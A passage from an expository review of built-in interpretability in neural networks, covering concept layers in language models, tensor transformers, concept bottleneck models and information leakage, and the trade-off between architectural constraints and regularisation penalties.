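The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights poorly. At a given size, removing more weights made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

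### An additive concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, leaves most of the transformer dense and adds structure near the end. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a layer before the final matrix expresses the model's internal list of numbers as a sum of directions for named concepts, further directions without names, and a remainder. If dᵢ is the direction of concept i and cᵢ is its strength, then the score for a token with row w is

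c₁(w·d₁) + c₂(w·d₂) + … + w·(everything else).

We can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible token. If the concept "geometry" adds 2 to the score of "degrees", removing it from the sum lowers that score by 2. This is the same additive form as the house-price model, with concepts in place of inputs. The layer contains 4 per cent of the language model's parameters.

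The exact split covers only the last step. Explaining how the transformer computes the strength of "geometry" still requires the methods researchers use for other dense networks. The names come from training signals, not from the architecture. Guide Labs built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Models of this type learn to match such labels through an additional loss, and the work Steerling-8B builds on uses another loss to keep the unnamed directions perpendicular to the named ones. If someone shuffled the labels before training, the split would be just as exact, but the names would be wrong. Information about a named concept can also leak into the other parts of the sum.

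Backpack language models, which Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, are additive but don't need concept labels. Each word has several fixed vectors, intended to capture its different senses, and the model adds these vectors with non-negative weights that depend on the context. The contribution of each vector can again be calculated exactly, but a person has to work out what each vector means after training.

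Madsen and colleagues say that the concept layer adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with the size of the model. They compared models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation, using both ordinary next-token predictors and models like Steerling-8B, which fills in several missing tokens at a time. This is the developers' finding about their own product. They describe the overhead as a fixed shift in the exponents that determine how models should scale with computation, which is not obviously a fixed overhead. A small shift may be unimportant in practice, but its effect can grow with scale. If one quantity grows as computation to the power 0.50 and another as computation to the power 0.49, their ratio changes by 7 per cent over a thousandfold increase in computation and by 15 per cent over a millionfold increase.

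They also report that their interpretability measures improved with scale. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Any larger model would be expected to predict labels better, so the reduced reliance on the remainder is better evidence about the structure. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because those models also differed in data and training methods, the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the concept layer reduces performance.

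### Tensor transformers

A bilinear feedforward layer lets researchers find eigenvectors directly from the weights, but the attention layers between such layers still use softmax. Tensor transformers replace softmax attention with products too. Attention normally compares a vector q at the current position with a vector k at each earlier position and uses softmax to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs used two pairs of vectors instead and set the weight to

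(q·k) × (q′·k′).

The whole model then consists of sums and products, apart from some normalisation steps, so methods for analysing one bilinear layer might extend to the entire network.

Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, combining bilinear or gated feedforward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how much training they needed to reach the same prediction error. Bilinear feedforward layers performed about as well as gated ones. The model that also had bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more training data.

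Riggs's own estimate is much less precise, ranging from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better than softmax attention. The bilinear models had about 10 per cent more parameters, and he assumed that a training step took equally long for every model, although softmax attention ran much faster with the software he used. In smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the code he started from had settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. If so, better settings might also help the larger bilinear models. Another alternative to softmax, reported in earlier work to be more efficient, performed so badly in his test that he could not rule out a programming error. He did not measure whether the bilinear models were easier to interpret.

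## Arguments for and against relying on structure

Designers of tensor transformers accept less efficient training to get a structure they can analyse exactly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what that structure guarantees and whether a regularisation penalty could guarantee the same.

### A guarantee on every input

A regularisation penalty acts only on the training data, whereas an architectural constraint holds on every input. Someone who needs to know how a model behaves on new inputs should therefore rely on a constraint. *The Standard Interpretable Model* applies this reasoning to any requirement that a designer can write as an equation. Adding the requirement to the loss only encourages the model to satisfy it locally, while building it into the architecture guarantees it everywhere and makes the extra loss unnecessary.

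Even on the training data, most penalties control only an average. In the house-price model, an average Q² of 100 could come from an interaction of 10 in every comparison, or from an interaction of 100 in one comparison out of a hundred and none in the rest. In the second case, the plots of f and g would be badly wrong for a few houses, and the average would not show which.

A constraint also has no strength to tune, and training cannot violate it to reduce the error. But designers have to make other choices. Cranmer and colleagues could recover the forces with a narrow channel because they already knew how many components a force has. A wrong choice of this kind can be harder to correct than a badly chosen penalty strength λ, because enough data can outweigh a penalty of fixed strength but not a constraint.

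### Explanations made after training

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, gave the best-known argument for built-in interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation made after training is a second, simpler model of the original. Nobody would need the original if the explanation matched it on every input, and the explanation is wrong wherever they differ. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in one out of ten, and a defendant or patient usually cannot tell whether theirs is that case. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand without a separate explanation.

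Gao and colleagues describe the same mismatch in methods for studying language models. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's internal activity only approximately, and a classifier can detect a property inside a model that the model does not use. Changing the internal activity and observing the output is more reliable, but it produces many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

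An explanation can compute exactly the same function as the model and still be easier to read, as with the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, so one premise of Rudin's argument is too strong. This objection doesn't weaken the case for structure much, because only the layer's form makes the exact rewriting possible.

A more serious objection is that exactness guarantees the form of the parts but not their meaning. In the town where size and age add up to 150, the models 2 × size and 300 − 2 × age make the same predictions, and each is its own exact explanation, but only the second uses age. Rudin's defenders could reply that each explanation is true of its model. Someone who reads 300 − 2 × age learns that this model relies on age, and can object to that. This reply works because everyone knows what "age" means, so it is much weaker when the network has to learn the parts, because a part's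 label can then be wrong.

### How a concept score can carry more than its concept

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) presented a widely used design with learned parts. One network takes an input, such as an X-ray of a knee, and scores several named concepts, such as bone spurs, which people have labelled in the training data. A second network receives only these scores and predicts an outcome, such as the severity of arthritis. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct the score and obtain a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that these models predicted outcomes about as well as ordinary networks.

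The main argument against relying on structure is that an architecture limits which parts of a network communicate, but usually not how much each part can convey. A number with several decimal places can convey far more than a yes or no, and training rewards any extra information that improves the prediction. The labels on the parts can therefore mislead the reader even when the network has exactly the intended structure, a problem researchers call *leakage*.

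Suppose bone spurs add 2 to a patient's arthritis grade, a narrowed joint adds 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Bone spurs are the only named concept.

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | True grade | Yes-or-no score | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| yes | no | 2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |

A predictor given the yes-or-no score can do no better than guess a grade of 0.5 for patients without spurs and 2.5 for patients with them, so it is always half a grade off. A predictor given the leaky score can calculate the grade exactly as (score − 0.05)/0.3. The leaky score also identifies bone spurs perfectly, because it is above 0.5 exactly when they are present. It carries two bits of information, one about the spurs and one about the joint, although it is labelled as a score for spurs only.

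A doctor examines a patient with spurs and a normal joint, and confirms the spurs by changing the score from 0.65 to 1. Although the spurs are real, this change makes the prediction worse by raising the grade from 2, which is correct, to 3.2.

This model even seems to meet the three conditions for interpretability that *The Standard Interpretable Model* formalises. The score rises whenever bone spurs go from absent to present, the output depends only on the score, and the formula connecting the two is linear, so a person can follow it. The conditions do not limit how much the score can vary among patients who have spurs.

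### Experiments on leakage

Designers can train a bottleneck model in three ways. In *joint* training, the concept network and the predictor learn together, and the training objective is the outcome error plus the concept error multiplied by a strength λ. In *sequential* training, the concept network learns first, and the predictor then learns from its scores. In *independent* training, the predictor learns from the true concept values and receives the concept network's scores only after training.

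Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compared all three on knee X-rays with ten concepts. They also trained models with only one concept each and compared their errors with those of a predictor given that concept's true value.

| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
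| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single concept was almost as useful as all ten, so the scores must have carried much information about the arthritis grade beyond the concepts they were named after. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only reliable method, and describe both sequential and independent training as similar to using the true values. But sequential training gave a lower error than using the true value for nine of the ten concepts, and independent training did for six, so smaller amounts of information probably leaked with these methods too.

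Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, directly demonstrated leakage in sequential training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained neither digit, so the correct answer was always no. A predictor given only these scores should have been unable to tell odd digits from even ones, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. They explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it contains information about the image even if the answer never changes.

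A predictor can also perform well using meaningless concepts. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. The table shows how accurately a predictor used these concepts to distinguish odd from even digits. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
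|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The yes-or-no values also became more useful as their number grew, because a hundred answers to arbitrary questions describe an image fairly well. Each answer here encodes only its own concept, but a reader could still mistake the high accuracy for evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had named concepts for the signs of only two of the numbers. Those two signs match half the time, and then they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number and can only be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is 75 per cent. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the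 limit at about 83 per cent, but their predictor trained on the true concepts reached 75.) The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent because it had passed information about the third number through the scores for the other two.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried to stop leakage by giving the model a free variable for whatever the concepts leave out. The variable did not consistently represent the sign of the third number, and the concept scores continued to leak. In a separate experiment on digits, removing the correlation between concept scores did not stop leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

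### The price of blocking leakage

A tighter structure can stop concept scores from passing extra information to the predictor. If the predictor learns from true concept values and receives only a yes or no for each concept, the scores have no decimal places that could encode it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore count such models as free of leakage by definition.

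The alternative is to penalise the extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add noise to each score and penalise its distance from a fixed value that depends only on the true concept. They tested several models on the robot-arm images of MPI3D, where the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. They measured leakage by how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, which was not a named concept.

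| Model | Uncertainty removed by leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, each predicted in turn | 28.2% | 24.2% |

The standard model's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leakage. Yes-or-no values and the strong penalty reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so on this task structure and regularisation were about equally effective at keeping hidden information from the predictor. The penalty removes this information from the scores themselves, while the yes-or-no design leaves the underlying scores unchanged and discards the extra information afterwards.

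The penalty was less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. Even the strongest penalty reduced the leakage measure only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent, while accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult on such varied data.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept-based models need some leakage to be useful. He reasons that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and that a model without leakage cannot use what the list omits. For example, if "scales" is not on the list, the model will struggle to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if correcting the concepts still improves the predictions, and encourages this by also training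 the model to minimise its prediction error when all concepts are set to their true values. Critics reply that leakage prevents a person reading the concept scores from reconstructing how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no concept model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, even without leakage.

In practice, people correct only a few concepts at a time, which Espinosa Zarlenga's objective does not cover. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the objective on photographs of birds in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Each model had 50 named concepts and free variables for the rest. With the added objective, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2 per cent of the possible orders of correction, the error rose above its starting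 level at some stage.

Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty on every correction that increases the error. This lowered the share of correction sequences that passed through a harmful stage to 51.4 per cent, and the remaining harm was usually tiny. The penalty also reduced the largest increase in error by 92.6 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, though the concept predictions remained slightly less accurate than in models trained with neither addition.

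### Measuring what leaks

The simplest measure of leakage compares a model's performance with the best possible using the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above that limit, which gives 19 percentage points for the digits without fours or fives. This measure misses leakage in models that stay below the limit. Margeloiu and colleagues' models with all ten concepts had much higher errors than a predictor given the true values, so a similar measure would be zero for them, however much extra information their scores carried.

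Parisini and colleagues instead estimate how much more a score reveals about the outcome, or about other concepts, than the true concept does. They report that these measures predict well how models respond when people correct their concepts. However, a low value doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, had an outcome leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. Its leakage was low because it predicts the outcome from the image, bypassing its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues' measure, which tests for unnamed properties in the model's internal variables, gave an energy-based model one of the highest values on 3D-Shapes.

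*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes adding structure that restricts which concepts can influence each other and the outcome. This can stop a predictor from using an irrelevant concept, but it doesn't by itself limit how much information a relevant concept's score carries.

### Modules that do not do what their names suggest

The same argument applies to whole modules. A neural module network assembles a new network for each question from modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To answer "How many of the dogs are black?", it would find the dogs, keep the black ones and count them. This sequence explains the answer only if each module performs the function it is named after, but training on final answers rewards just the result of the whole sequence.

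In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether modules perform their intended roles. They compared the modules' intermediate outputs with what people would expect, on questions about pairs of photographs and about passages of text. The outputs often differed from the expected ones even when the networks answered accurately. For instance, a flexible counting module can do some of the finding and filtering itself, so the earlier modules don't have to produce the expected outputs.

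Subramanian and colleagues improved the modules in two ways, with little loss of accuracy. They trained some modules on examples of the correct intermediate outputs, and they made others less flexible. For example, a counting module that can only add up the probabilities of the objects it receives cannot correct a mistake by the "find" module, so the "find" module has to identify the right objects. Tightening the structure helped where a looser one had failed, but the designers had to know each module's correct function to do this, and they also needed the examples of correct intermediate outputs.

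### When the task does not divide as assumed

Every constraint excludes some functions. If the true relationship is among them, the model must either make errors or represent the excluded part in a way that the structure does not reveal. An additive decoder, for example, makes errors when objects overlap, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that softmax linear units hid some features in small values. Imposing a division on a task is therefore risky when the designer is unsure how the task divides.

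*The Standard Interpretable Model* calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. In the arthritis example, however, the trade-off comes from the list of concepts, because no model that uses only the presence of bone spurs can have an average error below half a grade. The remedy is to add a concept or allow a remainder.

In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (2021), Finzi, Benton and Wilson showed how to build a symmetry into a network while still allowing departures from it. One such symmetry is that rotating a physical system should rotate the predicted forces by the same angle. Each layer is the sum of a part that obeys the symmetry and an unrestricted part, and training penalises the unrestricted part much more strongly.

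Like the penalty on interactions in the house-price model, this penalty has less effect as the number of examples grows. With little data the network behaves almost as if the constraint were strict, and with enough data training can correct a wrong assumption. Finzi and colleagues found that networks with this kind of penalty did about as well as strictly constrained ones when the symmetry was exact, and better when it was only approximate or wrong.

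This is evidence that soft constraints help a model predict accurately. For interpretation, the benefit depends on what the unrestricted part does. If it is small and contains only the departure from the assumed structure, its size shows how wrong the assumption was. But Mahinpei and colleagues' free variable did not reliably take over the missing concept, so a designer cannot assume that the unrestricted part will contain only what the named parts leave out. Gao and colleagues' language model, CB-LLM, combines named concepts with an unrestricted pathway and uses an adversarial training objective to remove concept information from that pathway. Its architecture provides the separate pathway, but it relies on regularisation to keep the named concepts out.

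More data and computation might make built-in structure unnecessary, since a large flexible network could learn the same regularities. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this for symmetry in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), using simulated collisions between rigid objects. Networks with the symmetry built in learned from fewer examples, but ordinary networks could catch up with enough training on randomly rotated copies of the data. The networks with built-in symmetry did better at every computation budget tested.

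Neither study measured whether people could understand the networks. A network that has learned a symmetry from rotated examples may predict as well as one with the symmetry built in, but it is not guaranteed to preserve the symmetry on new inputs.

### How training can evade a penalty

Training lowers a penalty in whichever way reduces accuracy least, which may not be what the designer intended. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model has the property the penalty was meant to encourage.

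The concept error in joint training is an example. Some bottleneck models pass log-odds to the predictor instead of probabilities. Suppose the four kinds of patient in the arthritis example receive log-odds of −3, −1, 1 and 3. A linear formula still gives the correct grades, and the average concept error, measured by cross-entropy, is 0.18. Multiplying all four log-odds by ten lowers the error to about 0.00002, but the predictor can undo the change by dividing by ten, so the score still encodes the state of the joint.

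Designers can block particular ways for a model to evade a penalty. Almudévar and colleagues pull each score towards 3 or −3, depending on the concept, and add noise with a variance of 1. If the score shifts up or down by δ to signal the state of the joint, the penalty is δ²/2. A shift of 1 lets the predictor guess the state correctly 84 per cent of the time, and a shift of 0.1 only 54 per cent. Because the noise and the target values are fixed, the model can no longer lower the penalty by rescaling without losing the hidden information.

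Verghese and colleagues anticipated that a model could instead reduce their penalty on harmful corrections by changing its concept predictions, which might make those predictions less accurate. They therefore prevent the penalty from changing the concept scores directly and let it act only on the predictor and the free variables.

Tuning is harder to avoid. On the robot-arm images, accuracy was 92.7 per cent at one penalty strength and 24.9 per cent at another. In a real application, a designer could not choose the strength by measuring leakage directly, because the hidden properties have no labels. Almudévar and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with the concept labels instead, using measures that followed leakage fairly closely in their experiments.

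Penalties can express requirements that are difficult to build into an architecture. Verghese and colleagues, for example, want every further correction to improve the prediction, or at least not make it worse. An architecture with an incomplete list of concepts could hardly guarantee this, because whether a correction helps depends on the true outcome, which the model does not have during use.
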